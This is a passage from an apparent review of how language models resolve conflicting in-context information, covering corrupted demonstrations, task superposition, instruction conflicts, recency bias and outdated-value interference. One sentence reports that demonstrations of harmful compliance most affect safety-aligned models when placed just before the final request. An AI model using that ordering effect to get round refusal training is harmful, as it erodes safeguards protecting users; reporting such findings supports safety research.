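(0.9⁷ × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1⁷) = 9⁶ ≈ 531,000 to 1.

Even with a 30 percent error rate, the odds against 18 are about 160 to 1, so a model that still assigned it a probability of 12.5 percent would be giving the mistake far too much weight.

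| Policy | Chance of a right answer if the next item comes from the 7-to-1 mixture | Chance of a right answer if the odd example is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 87.5% | 100% |
| Match the proportions and draw an answer | 78% | 87.5% |
| Copy the odd example | 12.5% | 0% |

A single example that seems to contradict the others sometimes reveals the correct rule. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". If a third demonstration is Australia → Sydney, only "largest city" fits all three, so counting the first two as votes for "capital" would give the wrong rule.

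### One wrong example among several

Jiao, Wang and Hu designed their experiment so that following the majority of the demonstrations is correct. In the operator task, they tell the model to work out *the* mathematical operator, which implies that there is only one, so a demonstration that uses another must be an error. They gave four models (Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, Llama with 3 and 8 billion) four, six or eight demonstrations. They corrupted exactly one demonstration, trying each position in turn, and compared the result with that of the intact prompt. With four demonstrations, the operator task produced 720 pairs of prompts, from 60 questions, four positions and three random draws. The second task, translating invented words, worked the same way.

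One corrupted demonstration lowered average accuracy across the models, tasks and prompt lengths by 16 points, from about 90 percent to the mid-70s. The largest drop was 58 points, in the operator task. Accuracy fell even when correct demonstrations outnumbered the corrupted one by 7 to 1.

In the operator task, many of the new errors followed the corrupted rule. Among answers that changed from right to wrong, 81 percent followed it in Qwen3-4B and 71 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. The task has three possible operators, so choosing at random between the two wrong ones would match the corrupted rule about half the time, well below both figures. But these percentages cover only the answers that turned wrong. If accuracy falls by 16 points and 81 percent of the new errors follow the corrupted rule, that is only about 13 answers in every 100.

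The average drop is close to what a model would lose if it copied the rule of a randomly chosen demonstration and was otherwise perfect. Such a model would lose 25 points with four demonstrations, 17 with six and 12.5 with eight, or about 17 on average over all the positions. It would lose the same amount wherever the odd demonstration was, but the real models lost much more at some positions than at others. Jiao and colleagues trace this partly to attention heads that favor particular positions. A drop of 58 points suggests that the model's answers depended almost entirely on one demonstration.

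The prompts also asked these models to reason step by step, and the Qwen3 models ran in their thinking mode. The conflict significantly increased Qwen3-4B's average uncertainty about the next token, by about 22 percent, from 0.095 to 0.116 nats. For comparison, a fair coin flip has 0.69 nats. Most tokens in a piece of reasoning are routine, so the model may have been much less certain than this average suggests at the few points where it chose an operator.

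The scoring may have added some errors. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and if a response contained no marked final answer, the scoring program could use the last number in the text. If a response reached the limit while still comparing two operators, the program might have scored a tentative number as the final answer.

### Several answers at once

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts whose examples conflict even though each one is correct for its own task. Each prompt mixes demonstrations of three or four tasks in random order, 20 per task, and ends with an input to which all the tasks apply. One prompt, for example, shows sums with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, and ends with "91 + 83 →". The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on 100 prompts for each set of tasks. For each correct answer, they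 multiplied the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability that the model would produce it.

The models spread their probability over several tasks, a behavior Xiong and colleagues call task superposition. In all four sets of tasks, every model assigned a non-negligible probability to at least two tasks. For 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of about 52, 22, 13 and 11 percent to the four correct answers, one for each task.

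Perfect matching would have given each answer 25 percent, but the models favored some answers over others, and these preferences differed between models. On the sums, Llama favored numerals, Qwen favored English words, and GPT-3.5 had no strong preference. When the tasks were to give a country's capital, give its continent or write its name in uppercase, GPT-3.5 strongly favored the capital. Difficulty also mattered. All three models gave almost no probability to naming a word's last letter, even though half the examples in that prompt did so.

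Larger models gave each task's answer a probability closer to that task's share of the examples. Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters 60 demonstrations of six operations on a two-digit number, such as doubling it or subtracting one. They tried an even split and two uneven ones, including one in which a single task had half the examples and the other five had a tenth each. The probabilities from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were close to the proportions in all three splits.

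Perhaps the models learned this from mixed lists in their training data. To check, Xiong and colleagues trained a small transformer of about 86 million parameters from scratch. Each training prompt contained only one task, which was to return the character at a particular position in an eight-character string. They then tested the model with prompts that mixed "return the second character" and "return the sixth". When half the examples came from each task, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50 percent. A second model, which learned to add a fixed number from zero to nine, behaved similarly.

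The even split can't distinguish the policies, since a model that follows the majority would also favor neither task in a tie. The uneven mixtures are more informative, and in those the probabilities followed the share of examples. This is odd because the model had only ever seen one task per prompt. If it had learned that every prompt has a single rule, it should have treated the rarer examples as errors and given the more common rule almost all the probability, as in the 531,000-to-1 calculation. Matching may be a by-product of how transformers combine examples. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can do it by checking which task each demonstration fits, averaging the results, and weighting each task's answer accordingly. The proof shows only that such a network can exist, and training may produce something else.

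A related pattern appears in medical images. *BiasICL* (2025) gave vision-language models a fixed number of example images and varied how many had a positive label, meaning a malignant skin lesion or a collapsed lung. The models' positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. These examples don't contradict one another, because each label belongs to a different patient. But the models still carried over a proportion from the prompt, which would mislead them whenever the examples weren't representative of the patients being diagnosed.

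### How the two results fit together

Xiong and colleagues examined probabilities, while Jiao and colleagues examined only final answers from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives addition a 51 percent probability produces the same answer as one that gives it 99 percent. A model that perfectly matched the proportions of the examples would give the majority rule 87.5 percent in a 7-to-1 prompt, but greedy decoding would always produce the majority's answer, so the model's accuracy wouldn't fall.

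Jiao and colleagues' models lost accuracy, so matching combined with greedy decoding can't fully explain the results. Uneven weighting, which Xiong and colleagues observed directly, could explain the rest. If the odd rule's example is in a position that gets several times an equal share of the weight, that rule's share can exceed one half. Greedy decoding then outputs the odd rule's answer, and the output doesn't show the model's uncertainty.

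Jiao and colleagues have some direct evidence of the kind of split that Xiong and colleagues found. They asked a model to name the operator, and they read the probabilities of its answers from a late layer. When one in four demonstrations was corrupted, the correct operator had a probability of 39 percent and the corrupted one 22 percent. The corrupted operator therefore had 36 percent of their combined probability, although only 25 percent of the examples followed it.

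A longer answer tends to remove the split. Xiong and colleagues note that a model usually continues with a single task after its first token, which they call generation collapse. After "one", for example, the model continues with "hundred and seventy-four" and no longer gives the French or Spanish answer. Step-by-step reasoning probably has a similar effect. Once a model has written "the operator is multiplication", that statement is in its context window, and the rest of its reasoning will tend to follow from it. This would explain how a model can be divided between two rules and still give a confident argument for the wrong one.

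### Random errors among many examples

Jiao and colleagues' corrupted example shows a rule that the model could apply, but ordinary mistakes are more scattered. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on prompts that paired some demonstrations' inputs with outputs from other, randomly chosen demonstrations. Performance held up fairly well when fewer than 25 percent of the examples were wrong, but declined notably above that. Translation from English into languages such as Bemba and Ewe suffered most. The researchers suggest that the models knew these languages less well and so depended more on the examples.

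A model should withstand errors scattered across many labels more easily than errors that all favor the same wrong label. One of the datasets, Banking77, has 77 labels, so if a quarter of its examples are labeled at random, the errors spread over dozens of alternatives and no wrong label appears nearly as often as the correct one. In a two-label task, every error supports the same alternative. The effect of a 25 percent error rate can therefore depend heavily on how the errors are distributed, and it would be a mistake to apply this threshold to Jiao and colleagues' prompts.

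Newer experiments on noise have used small transformers trained for these tests, and their results vary. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), models still labeled new examples perfectly when 20 percent of the labels in a two-class problem were flipped, and did well even at 40 percent. They could also reproduce the wrong labels in the prompt, so they had stored the errors, but the errors did not affect new answers. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) found models to be much less tolerant of noise. Its models were given 39 points of a mathematical function and predicted the next. Adding random noise to just ten of the outputs made the predictions significantly worse, regardless of where those ten appeared in the sequence.

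The difference may come from the tasks. A two-class answer is entirely correct as long as the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, but a numerical prediction is more like an average, so every bad value shifts it a little.

A model can also look robust to contradictory examples because it makes little use of their labels. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reports that GEOM, a model trained on many small tasks to learn from examples, coped well when only 75 percent of the labels were correct. The researchers think this training made it rely less on how inputs and labels are paired. Min and colleagues gave a similar explanation for GPT-3's tolerance of random labels. In that case the model hardly registers the conflict, so it isn't resolving it by majority. Jiao and colleagues avoid this problem by using tasks that are impossible without the examples.

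Thoroughly inconsistent labels still seem to influence small models, whereas a sensible reader might ignore them and rely on prior knowledge. In Liu's test with five nonsense labels, the models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those labels. Liu argues that a rational learner would have treated such varied nonsense as uninformative.

### When an instruction names a different rule

Prompts often include both an instruction and examples, and the two can conflict by accident. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searched for instructions that would get a model to find rhymes. Four of the five best instructions told the model to repeat the input word, which technically rhymes with itself. These instructions scored well on their own, but adding demonstrations with real rhymes significantly reduced performance because the examples and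 the instruction called for different answers.

Tong and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The task was three-digit addition, with up to 50 demonstrations and the same final question each time. In two versions, the demonstrations gave the sum but showed the sign for a different operation, which works as a one-character instruction to follow the wrong rule. The sign was always multiplication in one version, and in the other it was chosen at random for each demonstration from multiplication, division and subtraction.

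Their theory predicts that the model can recover from the first kind of mismatch but may not recover from the second. In simplified form, it measures evidence in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add. Suppose each demonstration contributes α in favor of addition and a misleading symbol costs *c*. If the same symbol appears throughout, the theory treats it as one choice by whoever wrote the prompt, however often it is repeated. After *N* demonstrations, the balance is

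α*N* − *c*,

which becomes positive once *N* is larger than *c*/α. If each demonstration has its own misleading symbol, the costs add up as well, and the balance is

α*N* − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_N).

More examples then help only if each one contributes more evidence than its symbol takes away.

The results broadly matched this. Tong and colleagues tracked how much the log probability of each correct digit changed as they added demonstrations. With ordinary plus signs, it hardly changed. With a consistent multiplication sign, it changed a lot at first and then settled down. With varying signs, it still made large jumps late in the prompt. This measures the model's steadiness rather than its accuracy, and they used only one question, whose answer was always 1345. Still, the results suggest that a consistently wrong name for a rule causes less lasting trouble than an inconsistent one.

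A single sentence can sometimes undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, the model was told that "letter" means "mouse" and had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across all pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the newly assigned word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

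The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the question. "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses the word in its ordinary sense, made "mouse" the preferred answer again. "The letter eats crumbs", which follows the new definition, changed almost nothing. When they gave the opposite instruction, that "mouse" means "letter", and followed it with "The letter eats crumbs", the probability of "mouse" fell sharply and that of "letter" rose, so the sentence reversed the instruction's effect. Without an instruction, the same sentences had very little effect.

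Repetition alone cannot explain all of these results. It could account for both reversals, where the word in the inserted sentence became more likely. But after the instruction that "mouse" means "letter", the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" less likely, even though it repeated the word. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model weighs the instruction against the way the sentence uses the word. Their result comes from one mid-sized model, and the sentence always came after the instruction, so its later position may have strengthened its effect.

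Conversations produce the same kind of conflict. *IHEval* (2025) tests whether models keep to a main instruction, such as a formatting rule, over several turns. The average score fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 when earlier model responses or user instructions conflicted with the main instruction. In another task, the main instruction is to extract the verbs from a message, and a conflicting instruction is to translate the message into Spanish. Some models responded with the verbs in Spanish, which follows neither instruction properly. Scoring each answer as following one instruction or the other would miss this kind of blend.

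Repeated examples that contradict an instruction can also lead a model to stop following the instruction and follow the examples instead, as Camassa and Shiller (2026) found in work cited by Goworek and Dubossarsky. Scores on standard capability tests were a poor predictor of which models would do this, so users can't assume that a stronger model will keep following the instruction.

Instructions and examples may compete partly because models process them differently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that models mostly use separate attention heads for the two. Training can also change how much a model relies on each. In *Watch and Learn* (2026), researchers trained two copies of a vision-language model on the same examples, but stated the rule in the prompts for only one of them. That copy learned to read the rule and depended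 less on the demonstrations. It was also less affected when their answers were shuffled.

In 2023, Ying and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B a hint that the accompanying passage might be misleading. Both models then chose the misleading answer less often, but they gave more unusable replies, such as "I don't know", so their overall robustness hardly changed.

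## Does the earlier or the later pattern win in a long context?

The order of two conflicting patterns in a prompt can decide which one a model follows, but the experimental results seem inconsistent. When researchers rearrange demonstrations, the later ones often have more influence. Yet a model given a long series of updates to one fact often returns an old value when asked for the newest.

### The order of demonstrations

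In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3 tended to repeat labels from near the end of its prompt, which is known as recency bias. If a sentiment prompt ended with several negative reviews, the model was more likely to label the next one "negative". Lu and colleagues found in the same year that reordering the same demonstrations could greatly change accuracy. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, put the change at about 15 percentage points in either direction.

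Order still matters in newer models, though the typical effect is modest. *Order Matters* (2025) compares shuffling the same demonstrations with choosing different ones. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.020 across orderings and 0.023 across selections, or roughly two points on a hundred-point scale. Larger models varied a little less than smaller ones, among which GPT-5-nano was the most sensitive to order. Because these figures are averages, the effect could be much larger on particular prompts.

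Cobbina and Zhou moved a block of five demonstrations without changing their order. They placed it at the start or end of the system prompt (the instructions that open a chat), or in the user's message, before or after the question. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the smallest model sorted news stories by topic, moving the block shifted its accuracy by up to 20 points and changed up to 45.5 percent of its predictions. They also mention shifts of up to 50 points in the paper's introduction, so the size of the largest effect is unclear.

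The demonstrations in this test all agreed with each other, so the test measures how much a model uses a block of examples and gives little evidence about which of two conflicting patterns it prefers. The most disruptive position was after the question, an unusual place for examples. Moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt, both ordinary positions, changed under 10 percent of Llama-3 70B's predictions on an entailment task and over 20 percent of the 3-billion-parameter version's.

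Placing the block of examples at the start of the system prompt gave the best average results on four classification and question-answering datasets. But post-training teaches models to give the system prompt special weight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coming early from the effect of being in the system prompt. The best position also varied. For example, Llama-3 70B did far better on grade-school math problems when the examples came after the question.

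Recency seems to matter more when a model has little prior knowledge of the task. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) tested 24 orderings on each of eight kinds of task and found recency effects 43 percent stronger where prior knowledge was low. The paper reports a correlation of −0.49 between prior knowledge and recency, with a p-value of 0.033, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. With only eight data points, that correlation would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the test must have counted more than eight observations, and observations from the same task may not be independent.

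In Jiao and colleagues' invented tasks, one corrupted example did much more damage at some positions than at others. Position also matters for requests that models normally refuse. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that demonstrations of harmful compliance have the most effect when they come right before the final request.

Recency bias is not inevitable. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that had to learn invented labels from the prompt. They found about two dozen attention heads that work against whichever label appeared most recently. Disabling those heads left the model biased toward that label. A model's overall preference may therefore result from two opposing tendencies that partly cancel, which would help explain why it differs so much between models.

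In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on prompts without meaning and found no common preference for early or late text. Each prompt repeated one token up to 40 times among random tokens, with a different token following it each time, and ended with the repeated token. They then measured how much probability the model gave to each of the earlier continuations. Mistral-7B favored late continuations and Falcon-Mamba favored early ones. Gemma-2-9B favored those in the middle of the prompt when there were few repetitions and those near the end when there were many.

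### Asking for the latest value

Wang and Sun, whose blood-pressure example appeared earlier, built a prompt similar to those of Bajaj and colleagues, except that one of the possible continuations is correct. They first tell the model which categories to track, such as visual art, tools and landforms, then give it a stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock; landform: moraine". The updates come in random order, except that no category appears twice in a row. At the end, the model has to give the current value of every category, and its score is the share it gets right.

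The main experiment used 46 categories with 3 to 400 values each, so the longest stream contained 18,400 updates. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of values per category doubled. Nearly all the mid-sized models fell from 100 percent to zero over the roughly seven doublings from 3 to 400, losing about 14 points per doubling on average. The largest models kept fairly high accuracy.

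The errors changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually one of the values just before the last one. With more updates, wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream, and a few had never appeared in it. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that were not in the prompt, although many wrong answers still came from the first few updates.

Wang and Sun asked for the last value so that the model would have little searching to do. But in a random stream, the last values of 46 categories don't sit together. Someone reading backward from the end would have to go through about

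46 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/46) ≈ 203

updates before meeting every category. Some searching therefore remains, and the order of the stream does affect the result. When the updates came in a fixed sequence instead of a random one, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates that differed by model, and then collapsed.

A stream with more updates is also longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. Every text had 46 categories, with either 125 or 350 values each, and they varied only how many categories the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100 percent right when it had to track two categories and less than 5 percent when it had to track all 46. Length can't explain this difference, because both texts were equally long.

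The number of old values per category can't explain the failure either. With two categories to report, each still had at least 124 old values, and the model almost always found the latest value. The experiment varied how many answers the model had to give at once. It shows that a long text is not enough to cause the failure, but it does not isolate the effect of old values.

Wang and Sun also compared 30 open models. Larger models resisted interference better, but the length of the context window made no significant difference. In three of four pairs, a reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning counterpart. These were early reasoning models, and the tests went up to only about 100 updates per category because the models used up their output limit.

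### First value against last value

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models streams of text containing 46 categories with 3 to 300 values each, and asked two questions about the same text. Asking for the last value in each category tests proactive interference, while asking for the first tests retroactive interference, in which later material disrupts recall of earlier material. Thirty-nine models completed every level.

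First-value accuracy averaged 93.9 percent with three values per category and was 96.0 percent with 50, then fell to 72.9 percent with 100, 45.5 percent with 200 and 24.6 percent with 300. Last-value accuracy fell from 94 percent to 3 percent. Similar tests in people usually show the reverse, with new material disrupting old memories more than old material disrupts new ones.

To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj computed the area under each accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, but the gap varied widely.

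| Model | First-value score | Last-value score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 160.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Chattaraj and Raj take the low correlation between the two scores (0.21) as evidence of two separate mechanisms. But with 39 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

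They also argue that failures on first values differ in quality from failures on last values, though both consist mostly of the same two errors in somewhat different proportions. When models failed on first values, they gave no value 50.8 percent of the time and a wrong value from the right category 46.0 percent of the time. For last values, the figures were 42.5 and 56.1 percent. Invented values made up less than 1 percent of the errors on either question, whereas Wang and Sun saw many at high counts.

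The positions of the wrong values are weaker evidence than they seem. Chattaraj and Raj report that wrong answers to the first-value question come from late in the stream, and wrong answers to the last-value question from early in it. The design makes this unavoidable, because with three values per category, a model that misses the first can only return the second or third, and one that misses the last can only return the first or second. As the number of values grew, the average position of the errors moved toward the middle, as it also would if the model picked values from the stream at random.

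The first-value and last-value questions probably aren't equally hard. Chattaraj and Raj describe each stream as 46 initial pairs, one per category, plus the updates. If the initial pairs open the text, a model can answer the first-value question by copying the first 46 pairs, while the last values are scattered over roughly the final 200. This layout may explain part of the advantage for first values. The study also has no control for total length, which rises with the number of values, from 138 pairs to 13,800.

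Some results are hard to believe. GPT-5 and o1 both scored 186.4 on first values, although with 300 values GPT-5's accuracy was 38 percent and o1's was 100 percent. If straight lines join the measured points, a model that was perfect up to 200 values and fell to 38 percent at 300 would score only about 182. Llama-3.2-3B got 0 percent with three values per category and 76 percent with 300. Five models from three companies have the same first-value score, 162.5.

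The most quoted contrast, o1's 186.4 against 22.0, also looks odd. A model would get a last-value score of 22.0 if it were perfect with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. A problem with the replies or the scoring seems as likely a cause as interference, although Chattaraj and Raj excluded sessions in which their program found answers for fewer than half the categories.

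The study also does not settle whether larger models do better. Size predicted first-value scores but not last-value scores. However, the sizes of the commercial models are estimates, and the list gives GPT-5-nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

A few bad rows could not have produced the main result, though. The 39 models averaged 3 percent with 300 values, so at most one of them could have scored perfectly. Almost every model failed when it had to give the latest values of 46 categories at once from a stream that long.

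### Old values or long text?

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) controls for prompt length, which the other two studies do not. It varies the number of old values of one variable and adds unrelated lines to keep the prompts equally long. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had no old values, and its accuracy fell as they increased. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and two models of about 70 billion parameters stayed accurate with more old values but made mistakes with 64, although they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it contained no old values.

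A harder version used 384 pairs of user and assistant messages about topics such as meeting rooms and delivery routes. The variable in question had 256 old values, and a later message repeated one of them but called it obsolete. The table shows how many of 36 answers were correct and how many gave an old value, along with the results when neutral text replaced the old values.

| Model | Current value | Old value | Correct without old values |
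|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answer | 0 | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 3 | 31 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence of reasoning | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 34 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 36 | 0 | 36 |

This is the clearest evidence that old values themselves cause errors, and that newer reasoning models can overcome them. GPT-5 scored perfectly here but had a middling last-value score in Chattaraj and Raj's test, where it had to give 46 values at once instead of one. The number of answers required seems to matter a great deal, as in Wang and Sun's fixed-length experiment.

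Newer models also did well when they had to act on updated information. Guo and colleagues gave four reasoning models long histories of changing requirements and asked them to book venues or schedule sessions. The models chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and the remaining replies were unusable or incomplete rather than out of date.

The models had much more trouble when each update depended on earlier ones. In another test, a log listed 2,048 operations on 16 slots, each holding a parcel or a software build. A typical operation cycled the contents of two, three or four slots, and some operations didn't count because they were tests or had been aborted. GPT-5.6 Sol named the current contents of a slot correctly in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of 40, with nine of its replies cut off at the output limit. Both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final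 contents.

This task differs from picking the last of many stated values because the answer never appears next to the slot's name in the log. The model has to trace it back through many moves, and one mistake can make it name an earlier occupant. Guo and colleagues tested the models without tools. They computed the correct answers by replaying each log with a program, and a model that can run code could do the same, so we can't infer from poor results on these logs how an agent with a code interpreter would perform.

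### Why the newest value can lose to older ones

A model with a recency bias can still give an outdated answer, because the second-to-last value also appears late in the context. When Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value in Guo and colleagues' first test, it strongly favored the most recent of the old values. That value accounted for all 54 errors when there were two old values, 81 percent of errors when there were four and 44 percent when there were eight, where random choice would give 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. The errors Wang and Sun found at low counts also came from just before the end.

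Guo and colleagues tested the effect of position more directly in conversations about people's preferences. Each conversation included a statement that an old choice was no longer current, and the question included an instruction to ignore later mentions of earlier choices. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old choice 14.8 percent of the time when the statement was far from the question and 36.7 percent when it was close, even though the statement marked the old choice as obsolete. GPT-4o never answered with an old choice in either version.

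Chattaraj and Raj's results don't fit this account. With three values per category, when their models got the last value wrong, they tended to give one from nearer the start of the stream. On comparable prompts from Guo and colleagues, with two old values and a current one, the only old value models gave was the more recent one. Guo and colleagues' prompts asked about one variable, while Chattaraj and Raj's asked about 46. The studies also used different models, and nobody has shown which difference is responsible.

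Numbers may matter along with position. Guo and colleagues describe a simplified one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of the attention. Suppose the current value gets *r* times as much attention as each of *k* old ones. The probability of a current answer, as opposed to an old one, is then

*r* / (*r* + *k*).

If *r* is 10, the latest value's share is 91 percent with one old value, 50 percent with ten and 9 percent with a hundred. The latest value has more influence than any other single item, but more than ten old values together outweigh it. Unrelated text does not change this ratio, which fits the results of the length controls.

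The formula can't be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues used greedy decoding, as Jiao and colleagues did. With *r* at 10, the current value is still the most probable, because each old value has only a tenth of its share. For the model to answer wrongly, either an old value must receive more attention than the current one, or the mixture of values must be too blurred for later layers to read correctly.

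Many transformers use rotary position encoding, in which the attention score depends on distance through a sum of waves, so a nearer value doesn't always score higher. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. A current value at distance 1 is favored over an old value at distance 5 by odds of about 6 to 1. Moving both values five positions farther from the question reverses the odds, even though the current value is still nearer. Real models combine many waves and can learn to compensate, so the example shows only that the encoding doesn't guarantee a preference for the newest value.

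Chattaraj and Raj suggest instead that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and they did not examine attention. They also call the weakness with recent values an architectural property, but training clearly affects position preferences. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and measured how strongly selected attention heads favored recent tokens. The measure was zero before training and rose gradually during it.

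### Remedies

Telling a model to forget old values has little effect on accuracy. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" into their streams of updates, and at 100 updates per category accuracy changed by less than 10 points. The wrong answers clustered around the instruction and were often values from just before it. Asking models to say where the answer would be didn't help either. They correctly said it was at the end but still gave the wrong answer.

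Wang and Sun got better results by interrupting the stream with a fake exchange, which consisted of a question about the current values, a made-up reply from the assistant and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash was then as accurate with 150 updates per category as it normally was with 30 to 45. The old values were still in the prompt, but they now looked like part of a finished task. Accuracy still declined as updates were added, and the method is of little use when earlier information will be needed later.

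Guo and colleagues compared two possible solutions on their preference conversations. One was to state the current value again right before the question. The other was to intervene inside the network, raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No help | Attention adjusted | Reminder before the question |
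|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |

The two Llama models still missed nearly a third or more of the answers when the correct value was stated just before the question. Adjusting attention helped all five models, but a simpler version with a fixed adjustment barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. Both remedies depend on a program that has already worked out the current value, and that program could answer the question itself. The attention method is more useful as evidence that misdirected attention contributes to these errors than as a fix to deploy.

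Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, added a small trained network to a transformer to detect outdated entries and reduce the attention they receive. With ten updates, this method reached 97 percent accuracy, while five alternatives, including leaving the context unmodified, stayed below 18 percent. But the transformer had only 793,000 parameters, and the alternatives did badly even with the fewest updates, where Wang and Sun's larger models were mostly right. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the method would help a full-sized model.

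The simplest fix is to keep old values out of the prompt. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) describes a test with 130 questions about current values. When the context contained only current information, the model got 95.4 percent right and gave an outdated value once. When the context also included the old value, but clearly stated which one was current ("was A; is now B"), accuracy fell to 84.6 percent and the model gave outdated values for 19 questions (14.6 percent).

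An explicit warning may make old material less harmful. Another test in the same paper used 40 invented scenarios about how a piece of software behaves. A model that saw only an outdated summary got none right. With only the current source text it got 39 right, and with the source text, the outdated summary and a warning, it got all 40. Forty invented scenarios are too few to show that warnings generally work, especially since Wang and Sun's instructions had so little effect.

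Removing outdated values gets harder when one update changes which other facts matter. *Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly meeting that moves from Room A to Room B. To say which floor the meeting is on, a model now needs an old note about Room B, but a search based on the question may miss that note because the question doesn't mention Room B. The paper's system uses a language model to extract simple facts from the history in advance and keeps the latest version of each. When a question arrives, a program starts from the names in it, follows the current facts from one to the next, and passes the relevant original notes to the model that answers.

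On 400 questions that required several such steps, the system got 78.25 percent right. A version that chose its notes using the old facts and then updated those notes got 21.5 percent. Both got 97.25 percent on questions that needed a single fact. The second version never showed the model an outdated value for a fact it had extracted, so the gap comes mainly from missing notes.

Giving the model every current fact isn't enough either. In a related test, two small Qwen3.5 models given the complete list with no outdated values answered only 22.5 percent of the multi-step questions correctly, against about 80 percent with the selected notes. Song and colleagues also report 5 percent for a model that read the raw history, but a length limit cut off part of the text for 600 of the 800 questions in the full test, so the 5 percent figure doesn't show how well a model handles old values in a complete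 history.

The method relies on a rule that the latest statement always overrides earlier ones, but people often imply that a fact has changed without saying so. Someone who mentions a new job in another city has probably also changed their commute. *STALE* (2026) tests such implied updates with 400 scenarios and finds that models may recognize that a memory is outdated and still fail to apply the change. Questions that assume the old fact is still true also easily mislead them. A system that resolved conflicts when saving each memory, rather than when answering a question, did substantially better.

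Permanently deleting old values would create a different problem, since a doctor may want the blood pressure at triage as well as the latest reading. Song and colleagues' system keeps the original notes after an update and only changes which of them it passes to the answering model.

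## How many examples does it take to change a model's answer?

With eight flipped-label examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the reversed label for most film reviews, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance accuracy even with 32. A theory of in-context learning should help explain such differences, and the best-developed one treats a model's answer as an inference about which task the prompt shows. Each example updates that inference by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

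### Inferring the task from the examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a concept. The examples in the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" share a concept even though the prompt isn't a biography, and GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

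In this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it learned in training, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

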